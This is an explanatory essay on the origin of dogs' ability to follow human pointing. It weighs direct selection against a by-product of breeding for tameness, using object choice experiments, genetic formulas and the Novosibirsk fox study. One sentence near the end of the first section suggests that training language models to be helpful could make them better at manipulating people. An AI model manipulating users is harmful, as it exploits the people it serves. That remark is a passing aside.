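# Whether social intelligence must be selected for directly or can arise as a by-product of selection for friendliness

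## The question and the terms it needs

Domestic dogs are unusually good at following human gestures. When a person hides food under one of two cups without a dog seeing which, then points at the right cup, the dog tends to go to it. In most experiments, wolves and chimpanzees do this less readily. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about where this skill came from. The answer depends on whether skill at reading others evolves only when selection favours that skill, or can also arise as a by-product of selection for something else, in this case a friendly temperament.

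Kaminski and Nitzschner (2013), in *Do dogs get the point?*, set out the two main answers. On the "adaptation hypothesis", people bred the dogs that read human signals best, because those dogs were the most useful for hunting and herding. On the "by-product hypothesis", people bred the dogs that showed little fear or aggression, and skill at reading gestures followed from the change in temperament. Much of the interest in the by-product hypothesis comes from a 2005 experiment in which fox kits from a line bred only for tameness followed human gestures better than kits from an unselected line. Hare (2017), in *Survival of the Friendliest*, extends the by-product explanation to humans, arguing that their social skills arose in much the same way.

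### Friendliness, social intelligence and selection

*Friendliness* here means a disposition to approach others and to tolerate or seek contact with them, with little fear or aggression. It need not involve kindness. Hare, who prefers the word "prosociality", includes positive acts with selfish motives, so a dog that greets strangers because they sometimes carry food still counts as friendly. *Tameness* is friendliness towards humans as breeders measure it, by how an animal reacts to a person's approach and touch. In the fox experiment, as Kaminski and Nitzschner describe it, a person reached into the cage and recorded whether the fox came up to the hand calmly, shrank from it or attacked. This measure is narrow, because a fox could pass it and still be savage to other foxes.

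*Social intelligence*, or social cognition, is the ability to read, predict and respond to what others attend to, want or intend. It ranges from noticing which way someone is looking to *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use these to predict what they do. An animal can have some of these abilities without the others. Dogs steal less forbidden food from the floor when a person is watching than when she has her eyes closed or her back turned, so they respond to attention. But in another experiment that Kaminski and Nitzschner review, a person saw one toy being put in place but not the other, then asked the dog to fetch. The dogs showed no sign of taking into account which toy she knew about.

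In *direct selection*, individuals reproduce, or people keep them, because of the trait in question. A *by-product* is a change in one trait caused by selection on another, which geneticists call a correlated response. If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest hens and their eggs also get bigger over the years, body weight has changed through direct selection and egg size as a by-product, because the farmer never considered the eggs. A by-product can still be useful. Bigger eggs may be worth a lot, and once the farmer notices them he may start selecting for them directly. Both processes then affect egg size, and their effects are hard to separate. This is even harder with dogs, because nobody recorded which traits the first dog keepers were choosing for.

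### Three ways to get a better score

"More socially intelligent" can mean at least three things, and a single test often can't distinguish them. An invented mammal, the tarrow, can serve as an example. When a human points to whichever of two cups hides food, wild tarrows choose the right cup on 10 trials out of 20, no better than chance. People then breed only the tarrows that come calmly to a person's hand, for thirty generations. Their descendants choose the right cup on 15 trials out of 20.

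Perhaps breeding has given the tarrows an ability that no wild tarrow has, which is to work out where something is from another creature's movements. If so, bred tarrows should be able to use this ability with one another as well as with people, and a wild tarrow should fail the test however calm it is.

Or perhaps they are using an old ability with a new partner. Wild tarrows have always watched each other's heads to find food, but near a human, a wild tarrow is too busy looking for a way out to learn anything from an outstretched arm. Removing the fear reveals the skill, an effect that can be called *unmasking*. In *The emotional reactivity hypothesis and cognitive evolution*, Hare and Tomasello (2005) proposed something similar, that animals with altered temperaments began to apply inherited abilities to social problems they had previously been too afraid, aggressive or uninterested to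 engage with. If this happened in tarrows, wild ones should do well when another tarrow gives the signal.

The simplest possibility is that the bred tarrows read humans no better than their ancestors did and just want to interact more. A person who points at a cup puts a hand near it, so an animal that likes hands will walk to the hand and find the food. *Is there a simple recipe for how to make friends?* (Miklósi and Topál, 2005) raised this objection to the fox experiment, arguing that the breeders had in effect selected for the behaviour that the test then rewarded. An experimenter can easily check this in tarrows by standing next to the empty cup and pointing across at the full one. An animal that only likes hands will go to the empty cup.

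All three histories produce 15 out of 20.

An animal's wish to interact can also raise its score if the experimenter counts refusals as errors. Imagine a wild tarrow that goes to a cup on only 12 of its 20 trials and picks correctly on 9 of them. When it chooses, it is right 75% of the time, exactly as often as its tame relatives, but if refusals count as errors, it scores 45%. Kaminski and Nitzschner recount how one team scored "no choice" as wrong and found that wolves outdid dogs, after which another team dropped those trials from the same data and the wolves' lead vanished. In one condition of *Free-Ranging Dogs Are Capable of Utilizing Complex Human Pointing Cues*, a person pointed for 60 dogs. Only 30 approached the bowls, and 24 of those went to the right one, which is 80% of the dogs that took part but 40% of all the dogs tested. The 80% is the better guide to skill, because the 40%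 also reflects willingness. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* also separates skill from willingness. With a barrier in place, dogs more often failed to choose, but their percentage of correct choices did not fall significantly.

Lea and Osthaus (2018) argue in *In what sense are dogs special?* that anyone who claims a cognitive difference between species must separate it from differences in the senses, movement and motivation. They add that upbringing also affects test scores, so the animals should have grown up in similar conditions. Selection for friendliness changes motivation by design, which makes a cognitive difference harder to isolate here than in most comparisons.

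### The object choice task

The two-cup test is called the *object choice task*, and much of the evidence on dogs and foxes comes from it. One of the most fully documented versions is in *ManyDogs 1* (ManyDogs Project, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023), a study in which 20 research sites ran the same procedure.

The test begins with a warm-up. The dog eats a treat off the floor, then learns to touch a cup to get the treat beneath it, then watches the experimenter put food under one of two cups and must choose the right one on four of its last six attempts. In the test itself, the experimenter shows the dog a treat, hides it under one of two cups behind a screen, removes the screen and slides the cups a metre apart. She points at the cup with the food for two seconds, puts her hand back and looks at the floor. The handler then releases the dog, which has 25 seconds to make one choice by touching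 a cup with its snout or a front paw. It eats the treat if it chooses correctly and otherwise sees the bare floor under the cup. The food changes sides irregularly between trials.

With two cups, chance is 50%, the score expected from a dog that guesses or always goes left. Many dogs favor one side, and 78% of the dogs strayed more than 10% from an even split. In a short test, a single dog can also score well by luck. A guessing dog gets six out of six once in 64 attempts, and at least five out of six about once in nine, so researchers rely mostly on group averages.

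Dogs might find the food by smell instead of following the gesture, so experimenters usually make both cups smell of food. The ManyDogs Project did this by taping a treat inside each cup. In a separate control, the experimenter hides the food as before but makes no gesture. If the dogs still find it more than half the time, something other than the gesture must be guiding them, whether a scent or an accidental hint from the handler. The ManyDogs teams used clean cups in these trials, which should have made the food easier to smell out, and the dogs were right 51% of the time.

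Bergquist and Horowitz (2026), in *From Control to Clue*, doubt that such a result tells us much about dogs' sense of smell. Before the no-cue trials, a dog may have had 16 trials with a pointing human, so it may take the missing gesture as a lack of guidance and not try to sniff. When they laid a scented string from the correct cup towards the dog, and an unscented one from the other cup, dogs chose correctly on 62.5% of trials. So dogs can use smell in this setting when the scent is easy to follow. But smell seems unlikely to explain their success with pointing. In an experiment that Kaminski and Nitzschner cite, dogs that could sniff both containers beforehand still followed a point to the wrong one 79% of the time.

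Dogs' scores depend a great deal on the kind of gesture. Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues (2025), in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication*, fitted 20 dogs with goggles that recorded where they looked, and compared several cues, including a pretend throw towards the correct bowl. The table shows the dogs' scores alongside those from the other two studies.

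| Study | What the person did | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| ManyDogs Project, 455 dogs | Brief cross-body point, after eye contact and speech | 53% |
| | The same point, after throat-clearing and no eye contact | 52% |
| | No cue | 51% |
| Völter and colleagues, 20 dogs | Point and look at the bowl | 72% |
| | Point only | 64% |
| | Look only | 57% |
| | Pretended throw | 50% |
| | No cue | 42% |
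| Bergquist and Horowitz, 48 dogs | Cross-body point with gaze and speech | 73% |

The 53% is statistically distinguishable from guessing because 455 dogs is a large sample, but it amounts to only three more correct choices in a hundred than guessing would give. The teams tested 704 dogs and left out 235 that did not finish all their trials, so the score comes from the more cooperative dogs. Anyone comparing scores from different laboratories needs to know what the person's arm and eyes were doing.

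### What a pass shows

A group that does well with a cue and no better than chance without one is using the cue, but the score alone does not show how.

Dogs choose the correct cup even when the person stands behind the empty one and points across at the other, so they are not just walking to the nearest hand. They also succeed from the first trial, so they do not learn to follow pointing during the experiment. They could still have learned it earlier, since a pet dog has had years to connect human hands with food. As evidence against a simple association of arms with food, Kaminski and Nitzschner report that dogs followed a point made with eye contact but basically ignored a very similar movement when the person was stretching out her arm to check her watch.

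So dogs seem to treat pointing as a signal, but they may not understand it as people do. A person who follows a point usually understands it as information from someone who knows where a thing is and wants her to know too. Kaminski and Nitzschner think dogs understand it as an order to go over there. In support of this, dogs ignored a pointing gesture when the experimenter was looking at somebody else, whereas children of 14 months can use a gesture meant for another person. A dog could ignore an order meant for someone else, but information would still be useful to it. The dogs that followed a point to a container they could have known was empty also fit the idea that they were obeying an order.

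Völter and colleagues credit dogs with somewhat more understanding. In their recordings, the pretended throw drew the dogs' eyes to the correct side, but pointing led their gaze from the hand to the bowl itself. The researchers take this as a sign that dogs understand that the gesture refers to something. The two views may be similar, since an order to go somewhere also has to specify a place. On either view, a dog that passes has responded to what a person wants, which is social intelligence as defined above, but it need not have any idea what the person knows.

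Failure on this task is also hard to interpret. Chimpanzees do badly on it, yet in other experiments they show a sophisticated grasp of what others see and intend. The task measures one social skill, with one kind of partner, in animals willing to take part.

Developers of artificial agents have reason to ask the same question, because they train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to be helpful and cooperative. This training might only make a model more inclined to please people, or it might also make the model better at working out what they want and believe, which would make it more useful and perhaps better at manipulating them.

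## How selecting for temperament could change social skill

### The case for direct selection

The argument that selection acts on social intelligence itself grew out of research on monkeys and apes. According to this *social intelligence hypothesis*, animals that live in groups do better if they can predict what their companions will do, so selection improves this ability over generations. Humphrey gave the best-known early version in *The social function of intellect* (1976). He was puzzled that apes could solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory when their lives in the wild seemed so easy. The gorillas he had watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play.

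This is a puzzle only if intelligence has drawbacks, since animals might otherwise have more of it than they need. Humphrey assumed that natural selection reduces any capacity an animal does not use. Dunbar (1998), in *The Social Brain Hypothesis*, pointed out that the human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* adds longer parental care and harder births to the drawbacks. Any explanation of an ability with such drawbacks therefore has to identify a benefit that outweighs them.

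Humphrey thought the benefit of intelligence lay in dealing with companions, which is harder than finding food. A chimpanzee that fishes for termites has to know what sort of stick to use and where to push it in, but it can learn this by trial and error or by copying an older animal. An animal competing with a groupmate, however, has to judge what the other will do from brief and ambiguous signs, and the groupmate may change its plans in response. Humphrey compared this to chess, in which a player thinks through several possible replies to each move.

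This demand can drive evolution only if differences in social skill can be inherited and the more skilled animals leave more offspring. Each generation then faces cleverer rivals than the last, which raises the demand again. Humphrey called this a ratchet and expected it to stop when settling social disputes took more time than the animals could spare.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later developed the competitive side of the argument as "Machiavellian intelligence", with deception as the typical case. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, report that deception is more frequent in primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. They also object that if companions mainly exploit each other, it is unclear why any animal would stay in the group. Humphrey's account partly answers this objection. He thought groups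 were worth living in because the young can learn from their elders, and that sympathy, a tendency to take on a partner's goals, tempers the selfishness. He treated friendliness as a restraint on how clever animals behave, not as the source of their intelligence.

The comparative evidence is mixed. Supporters have relied on a correlation between group size and brain size across primates, but according to *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*, newer analyses that cover more species and allow for shared ancestry challenge it. Brain size is also only a rough proxy for skill. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 animals from six species and found that a species' typical group size predicted its performance on a social task but not on a non-social one. This result need not be due to selection,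 because growing up in a bigger group also gives an animal more practice. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* describes evidence that an individual's social surroundings affect how its cognition develops. Humphrey had already mentioned wolves as a possible exception, with a complex social life but perhaps without the intelligence to match.

The adaptation hypothesis applies this argument to dogs. It is simpler than the original argument because dogs needed to predict humans, who were not evolving to outwit them, so it doesn't require an arms race. The amount of brain tissue a skill requires still matters. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs?*, doubt that dogs evolved more complex social cognition than wolves, partly because dogs have much smaller brains. Smaller brains are weak evidence against a narrow skill such as following a pointing gesture, which may need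 very little brain tissue, but stronger evidence against the idea that dogs became better at understanding minds in general.

### The emotional reactivity hypothesis

In *Human-like social skills in dogs?*, Hare and Tomasello (2005) proposed that dogs' unusual social skills first evolved as a by-product of selection on the systems that control fear and aggression towards humans. They called this the *emotional reactivity hypothesis*, where emotional reactivity is how strongly an animal responds with fear or aggression.

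The by-product explanation requires the ancestor to have already had some social skill. Wolves live in packs and hunt together, so they plausibly follow each other's movements and gaze. Something must also have stopped wolves from using this skill with people, and Hare and Tomasello suggest fear, aggression or lack of interest. Finally, wolves must have inherited differences in temperament, and the calmer ones must have had more offspring. Hare thinks this happened without deliberate breeding, when some wolves began to feed on scraps and faeces around human settlements. Under these conditions, the descendants of calm wolves would use their existing social skill with people, without anyone having selected them for it.

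Humphrey's assumption that an ability requiring many resources must bring a benefit is compatible with this account. Wolves already have the skill and benefit from using it among themselves, so using it with people as well takes few extra resources and needs no separate benefit. The assumption would be a problem if the by-product were a new ability that required many resources, because selection should then remove it unless it turned out to be useful.

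Hare and Tomasello added an optional second step. Once calm animals live around people, those that read people better may get more food or protection. Selection can then act directly on this skill and improve it beyond the ancestor's level. In a 2005 reply to critics, they conceded that there was no strong evidence of this in any species, and that selection on temperament alone might explain most of the change.

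This addition makes the hypothesis more believable as history but harder to test. If geneticists found signs that people had selected dogs for following gestures, a supporter could answer that this selection came later. How the skill first appeared in dogs remains in dispute.

It is also unclear whether dogs are calmer only with people or with other dogs too. Range and Virányi (2014), in *Wolves Are Better Imitators of Conspecifics than Dogs*, distinguish an earlier version of the hypothesis from a later one. In the earlier version, dogs lost only their fear and hostility towards people, so they should deal with other dogs about as well as wolves deal with wolves. In the later version, dogs became more tolerant in general, so they should also do better than wolves when members of the same species have to work close together. In *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*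 (2015), Range and Virányi argue that wolves were already tolerant and attentive enough, and that dogs only had to become comfortable around people.

### Three routes from temperament to skill

If breeding for tameness does raise animals' scores on tests that use human gestures, it could do so by removing an obstacle, by giving animals longer to learn, or through genes that affect temperament and social cognition separately. Hare and Tomasello mostly had the first explanation in mind, while Hare draws on all three.

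#### Unmasking

If unmasking explains the invented tarrows' better scores, breeding for tameness has not changed what they can work out. Anything else that makes a wild tarrow equally calm, such as hand-rearing, should therefore raise its score as much as thirty generations of breeding. The improvement also has a limit, because calmness alone cannot make a tarrow better at reading people than its ancestors were at reading each other.

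Unmasking can explain a social skill only if the ancestor already had it. If people bred the fear of humans out of a solitary species whose members never use each other's movements to find food, the animals would sit calmly in front of two cups but would still have to guess which one held food. Unmasking may explain why dogs use the skill with people, but something else must have produced it earlier, perhaps the pressures that Humphrey described. Both hypotheses could therefore be true of dogs. Direct selection could have produced the skill in their pack-living ancestors, and a calmer temperament could later have let dogs use it with humans.

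Social skills that an animal uses with its own species may also work less well with humans. Udell and colleagues point out that canids signal with their tails, their ears and the fur on their necks, which people cannot do, and that dogs do not signal with their forepaws. An animal that follows the direction of another's head might extend this to humans fairly easily, but an outstretched arm is less familiar, and the animal may have to learn what it means.

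#### A longer sensitive period

Breeding for tameness can give an animal more time for that learning. In dogs, the sensitive period for forming social bonds runs from about three weeks of age to at least 12 weeks, and perhaps to 16 in some breeds. In wolves it starts earlier and is shorter, so a keeper who wants a wolf to accept people has to start socializing it before it is two or three weeks old. In foxes bred for tameness, the period lasts about 12 weeks or more, compared with about six in ordinary foxes. Dogs also develop slowly in ways that keep them near people. Udell and colleagues describe a comparison in which wolf pups could climb out of a 45 cm pen at 19 days, while Malamute puppies could not get over a 15 cm barrier at 32 days.

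Udell and colleagues based their *Two Stage Hypothesis* on these differences. They argue that an animal must first come to accept humans as social companions, through contact during the sensitive period, to follow human gestures. It must also learn that human limbs predict where food and toys will be, which can happen at any age. It learns this by ordinary conditioning: a hand comes to signal food because the two keep appearing together, and the dog walks towards hands more often because it has been rewarded for doing so. A pet dog may get several such lessons a day without anyone setting out to teach it, as people reach out to fill its bowl, hand over a treat or throw a ball.

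Dogs quickly learn how to respond to people. Udell and colleagues cite pet dogs that learned to gaze at their owner's face for food after as few as three rewarded trials. Other pet dogs learned, in fewer than 30 trials, to go to the container their owner was *not* pointing at. Dogs that learn this quickly could easily have learned the usual meaning of pointing at home, although these experiments do not show that they did. Udell and colleagues also note that human infants start following an adult's point only after about nine months, and follow points to more distant targets at about 12 months. They therefore think it unlikely that puppies could understand another species' gestures without any experience of them. The comparison is suggestive at best, because infants' brains also mature over those months.

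On this account, selection changes how much opportunity an animal has to learn about people, but not its ability to learn. The same puppy raised among sheep should become good at reading sheep. Farmers do raise guard dogs this way, and the dogs choose to stay with the flock when a person approaches. Udell and colleagues count this as support for their account, but a dog could prefer the company of sheep without being good at reading them.

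The argument complicates a common kind of experiment, in which researchers rear wolf and dog pups in the same way to isolate inherited differences. Many weeks of that human company fall inside a dog's sensitive period but outside a wolf's. Udell and colleagues estimate that a keeper might have to fit 16 weeks of socialisation into three to give a wolf the equivalent. If dogs do better in such an experiment, the difference may well be inherited, but the inherited trait could be a longer sensitive period.

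#### Shared genes and brain systems

A single gene can also affect both temperament and social cognition, without fear or learning linking the two. Lynch and Walsh (1998) note in their genetics textbook that a gene almost always influences several traits, an effect called *pleiotropy*. For example, a gene that alters how the brain uses serotonin, a chemical messenger, might calm an animal by acting on one part of its brain and change its response to faces by acting on another.

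Hare names serotonin, testosterone and oxytocin as possible targets of selection because all three affect aggression. He also discusses the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo whose movements influence pigment, body shape and hormone levels. Changes in these cells might explain why animals bred only for tameness can develop patched coats, although the pattern varies between domestic species. Such changes would not by themselves explain why these animals follow a pointing gesture.

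Self-control links temperament to social skill more directly. Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, suggest that domestication made dogs better at inhibiting their actions. A dog that can restrain itself is less likely to bite and more likely to wait and watch while a person points. Gácsi and colleagues call their overall account "synergistic" because they think evolved changes and individual experience reinforced each other. For example, a dog that looks at people more readily also learns more from them.

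If the same genes influence tameness and social skill, breeding for tameness could make animals better at reading everyone, including their own kind. But a genetic change that calms an animal need not make it more attentive. It could even make the animal worse at reading others, because a less fearful animal might have less reason to watch them closely.

It is hard to distinguish this route from unmasking using brain measurements. Hare describes an imaging study in which women decided how to punish a rival who had provoked them in a game. Those who startled most easily showed the least activity in regions used for thinking about other minds. This could mean that temperament and social reasoning share a system in the brain, or that people who are upset stop thinking about what others have in mind.

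### How large a by-product to expect

Whatever the route, geneticists can estimate how fast a by-product should appear. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the standard formula:

CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r_G × σ_Y

Here X is the trait that breeders select, in this case tameness, and Y is a trait they ignore, in this case gesture-reading.

- CR is the correlated response, the change in the average of Y after one generation.
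- i is the selection intensity: how far the chosen parents exceed the average in X, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.
- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities. The heritability of a trait is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic differences they pass on to their offspring.
- r_G is the genetic correlation between X and Y.
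- σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y.

The formula gives the change in gesture-reading that results from selecting for tameness. If the chosen parents are i standard deviations tamer than average, the inherited part of tameness shifts by i × h_X genetic standard deviations. For each of these, gesture-reading shifts by r_G of its own genetic standard deviations. Multiplying by the genetic standard deviation of gesture-reading, h_Y × σ_Y, converts the result into test scores.

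Suppose breeders keep the tamest 10% of each generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, the animals they keep average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, a figure called the selection intensity (i). Suppose also that heritability is 0.35 for tameness and 0.40 for gesture-reading, and that the genetic correlation between the two traits is 0.3. These values are illustrative.

CR = 1.755 × √0.35 × √0.40 × 0.3 × σ_Y ≈ 0.20 σ_Y

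If the breeders had instead kept the best 10% at reading gestures, the gain would have been i × h_Y² × σ_Y = 1.755 × 0.40 × σ_Y ≈ 0.70 σ_Y. Selecting for tameness therefore improves gesture reading a little over a quarter as fast. It takes about five generations to raise the average by one standard deviation, to a level that only the top sixth of animals used to reach, while direct selection takes less than two. If the genetic correlation between the two traits is zero, selecting for tameness doesn't improve gesture reading at all, however strict the selection is.

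A quarter of the speed is still fast by evolutionary standards, and direct selection is four times as fast only if it is equally strong. With these numbers, breeding from the tamest 10% improves gesture-reading about as quickly as breeding from the best 70% of gesture-readers. Walsh notes that indirect selection can be faster than direct selection when the trait of interest is hard to measure and the other trait is easy to measure. That could fit early dogs, because it is easy to see whether a wolf growls, but a fair test of gesture-reading takes many trials and a cooperative wolf.

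Selecting for temperament can change social skill in the next generation only if the two are genetically correlated. If the tamest animals in a kennel are also the best at following gestures, but only because they had a patient keeper, the chosen parents will be good at following gestures but their offspring won't inherit that advantage. A difference between the chosen parents and the average also doesn't show which trait the breeders were selecting for. Walsh gives an example with oil, protein and yield in which the selected parents had more protein than average, even though selection was acting against protein, because selection for higher yield had raised it.

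### Why a genetic correlation does not reveal the route

A genetic correlation of 0.3 between tameness and gesture-reading could arise in several ways. A gene might reduce fear, allowing the calmer animal to show a skill it already had. The encyclopedia article *Genetic correlation* calls this "mediated pleiotropy", in which a gene affects one trait and that trait affects another. A gene might instead delay the onset of fear by a few weeks, making the adult tamer and giving the pup longer to learn about human hands. Or a gene might act on two brain systems at once. Neighbouring genes that offspring tend to inherit together can also produce a correlation, although it fades over the generations.

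Geneticists estimate the genetic correlation (r_G) from relatives, for example by checking whether tame parents have offspring that are good at gestures. They would in each of these cases, so the estimate would be the same.

Measuring the correlation between tameness and social skill in different populations could help show which route produces it. If it comes from unmasking, it should disappear in a population where every animal is calm, because fear no longer hides any animal's social skill. If it comes from learning during a longer sensitive period, it should disappear among animals that have had no contact with people. A correlation from genes that act on both traits separately could persist in both populations. The genetic correlation, r_G, is therefore not a fixed property of a species. Breeding for tameness may itself change it, so forecasts are more reliable for the next generation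 than for the next thirty.

### What each explanation predicts

Young, untrained animals are a useful comparison because they have had little time to learn. If people selected dogs for reading gestures, puppies might do it from the start. But selection could also have favoured dogs that learn about gestures unusually fast, in which case an untrained puppy might fail. A failure would therefore weaken the case for direct selection but not rule it out.

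Non-social tasks, such as finding food from a physical clue, are less decisive because direct selection for social intelligence could improve performance on them or leave it unchanged. Humphrey expected social intelligence to carry over to practical problems, and suspected that farming and chemistry began when people treated plants and materials rather like social partners. The lemur results fit a narrower effect. Fear can also complicate these tasks, since a wild animal may do badly on any problem if a person is standing next to it.

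A link between calmness and skill among individuals would fit unmasking, but only in groups where some animals are still fearful or inattentive. In the tests by Gácsi and colleagues, adult wolves that made eye contact with the experimenter sooner chose correctly more often, while adult dogs showed no such link. The researchers suggest that the dogs already looked at people almost as readily as they could. The analysis included only seven wolves, so the result illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

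Species whose ancestors lacked the skill would provide the hardest test of unmasking. To establish that the ancestors lacked it, researchers would have to show that calm wild animals fail even when the cues come from their own species.

The table sets out what to expect from animals bred for tameness, or, in the first row, for reading humans.

| Explanation | Untrained young animals | Non-social tasks | Individual differences | Ancestors that lacked the skill |
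|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct selection for reading humans | Succeed early, or learn unusually fast | No change if the skill is narrow, some gain if it is general | Skill runs in families and need not go with tameness | Skill can still evolve if individuals vary in something it can build on |
| Unmasking | Succeed if fear was the only obstacle; wild young do as well once calm | No change when no human is present | Calmer animals do better, until all are calm | No gain |
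| Longer sensitive period | Fail without experience of people and improve with it | No change, except on tasks learned from people | Skill depends on the amount and timing of human contact | Gain possible if the animal can learn what gestures predict |
| Shared genes or brain systems | Differ from wild young even when both are calm and inexperienced | Depends on the system; better self-control could help here too | Tameness and skill go together even with equal contact and no visible fear | Gain possible only if the shared system can produce the skill |

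## Foxes bred for tameness

One way to find out whether selection for friendliness changes social skill is to breed animals for friendliness alone and then test how well they read others. Dmitry Belyaev, a geneticist in the Siberian city of Novosibirsk, began breeding foxes for tameness in 1959, though his aim was to explain why domestic mammals so often have patched coats, floppy ears and curled tails when their wild relatives do not. He suspected that tameness mattered most in early domestication, and that the other changes followed from its effects on hormones and development. Lyudmila Trut, who later headed the research group, described the first forty years of the work in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

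### How the breeders chose their foxes

Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. He did this once in a cage and once in an enclosure with other pups, where it could go to him or to another pup. He repeated the tests every month until the pups were six or seven months old, and the breeders then assigned each fox to a class. Class III foxes fled or bit. Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendly response, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation the breeders had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked people as dogs do.

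A fox that calmly ignored people would get no further than Class II, so the breeders were selecting for an active interest in human company as well as a lack of fear. If the tame foxes turn out to be better at reading people, the reason could be either trait.

Trut's team did not train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so that a fox's class would depend more on its genes than on its upbringing. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to an experimenter. They also gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between females that reacted differently to people. According to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*, these experiments showed that tameness and aggression have a genetic basis.

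Selection was strict. Udell and colleagues report that only 3% of males and 8 to 10% of females became parents. Trut gives higher figures for the years before 1999, at most 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females. If tameness follows a bell curve, the parents were between 1.7 and 2.1 standard deviations tamer than the average for their generation, depending on whose figures are right.

In the sixth generation, 4 of 213 foxes were elite. The elite share of pups reached 18% by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. Udell and colleagues put it at almost half by the thirtieth, but Trut wrote in 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, that the elite made up 70 to 80% of the population. The two figures may describe different groups, since a lack of money had just forced the institute to cut its breeding herd from 700 foxes to 100, and the breeders presumably kept the tamest.

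If tameness follows a bell curve, these shares imply that its average rose by about 0.3 standard deviations a generation between the sixth and tenth generations, but only about 0.05 between the tenth and twentieth. Breeders would expect fast progress followed by slower progress if they were mostly selecting among genetic differences that the founders already had. A later genetic study of the foxes, *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, draws the same conclusion from the rapid change in the first ten generations.

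The foxes' bodies changed too. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of corticosteroids, hormones that help an animal cope with stress, was slightly more than half that of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. Their brains also contained more serotonin.

Their early development also gave them more time to get used to people. Trut reports that ordinary fox pups begin to respond to sounds on the 16th day after birth, and tame pups two days earlier. Ordinary pups readily accept people for about four weeks after they start to hear, and tame pups for at least ten. The tame line had reached this longer sensitive period by generations 28 to 30.

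### What Hare and colleagues tested

The breeders never selected foxes for reading gestures. As Harvard Magazine's *Best Friend Bests Chimp* (2003) explained before the results were in, this made the foxes a good test of the by-product hypothesis. If they could read human cues as dogs do, direct selection could not be the reason. Brian Hare, Trut and five colleagues published the results in 2005. A detailed account of their four experiments appears in Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?*

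The researchers first compared 11 tame fox kits with 11 dog puppies, all between two and four months old. Before testing, each animal had three or four play sessions with the experimenter, had to take food from her hand, and learned that food might be in either of two bowls. Each animal then had 18 trials, in which the experimenter pretended to put food in both bowls but left it in only one. She attracted the animal's attention, then pointed and looked at the bowl with the food, and kept doing so while an assistant released the animal. The foxes found the food well above chance level and as often as the puppies did. Their scores did not improve over the trials, so they were probably not learning the gesture during the test. Ten of the foxes also took a control test in which the experimenter looked at the fox instead of a bowl, and they could not reliably find the food.

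To find out whether breeding had made a difference, the researchers gave 17 tame kits and 17 kits from the unselected line, all three to four months old, a choice between two toys made of springy metal. The experimenter sat behind the toys, looked and pointed at one of them, and touched it so that it moved and made a small noise. She then moved both toys within the kit's reach. Every kit touched one of them. The tame kits touched the same toy as the experimenter more often than chance would predict, but the unselected kits did not.

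To check whether the tame kits were simply more attracted to things that move, the researchers repeated the toy test with an object, instead of a person, appearing to move the toy. This time the two lines did not differ significantly. The unselected kits chose the moved toy more often than they had when a person moved it, so they had noticed the movement, and the person seems to have deterred them. This is some of the best evidence for unmasking in the study, because it suggests that unselected foxes can follow a cue that they ignore when it comes from a human.

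The final comparison used the pointing test again, with tame and unselected kits. Both lines scored above chance, and the tame kits scored higher. Smithsonian Magazine's report that the ordinary foxes did not do well on tests of human gestures could suggest that they failed, but Udell and colleagues and Scientific American both describe them as better than chance. If unselected foxes can follow a point at all, thirty or forty generations of breeding did not create the ability. Breeding made foxes use it more reliably, as unmasking predicts, although a longer sensitive period could have the same effect.

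A complete lack of contact with people does not explain the unselected kits' lower scores. Both lines had limited contact with their caretakers, and Udell and colleagues report that the unselected kits got extra time with the experimenter to make them less afraid of her. They still scored lower, but the extra time may not have removed their fear. In the preparation for the toy test, tame kits were no more likely than unselected ones to approach a new person or object, but they approached much faster.

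The foxes scored the same as the puppies, but eleven animals per group are too few to show that the two groups are equally skilled. The pointing cue was also easy because the arm stayed up until the animal chose. Wolves raised among people can follow similar cues. *Animal Evolution* (2005), a commentary in the same journal, describes the foxes as having only "some of" dogs' social abilities.

### Attraction to hands

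Miklósi and Topál object that the breeders had in effect selected for the behaviour that the test rewarded, and this objection is stronger than it first appears. The breeders offered food by hand to pups in the tame line from the age of one month, and pups that came to the hand were more likely to be bred. In the pointing test, the experimenter also held out a hand, towards a bowl of food, so an inherited liking for hands would have led a fox to choose correctly.

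The preparation for the test could have added to this. Each kit had to take food from the experimenter's hand before its first trial, so by then it had at least one reason to expect food there. The lack of improvement over 18 trials rules out only learning that happened after testing began.

The toy results also fit the objection. The tame kits did better than the unselected ones when a human hand had touched the toy, but the difference was no longer significant when an object was used instead of a hand. Either a liking for hands or greater skill at reading people could explain this pattern.

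The unselected kits are slightly harder to explain this way, because they also followed the point more often than chance even though nobody had bred them to approach hands. They may have been using the gesture, in which case the tame kits probably were too. But even ordinary farm foxes get their food from people, and a kit that had just eaten from the experimenter's hand could have learned to go towards it. The objection therefore still applies, and it is strongest for the difference between the lines, which is the result the by-product hypothesis depends on.

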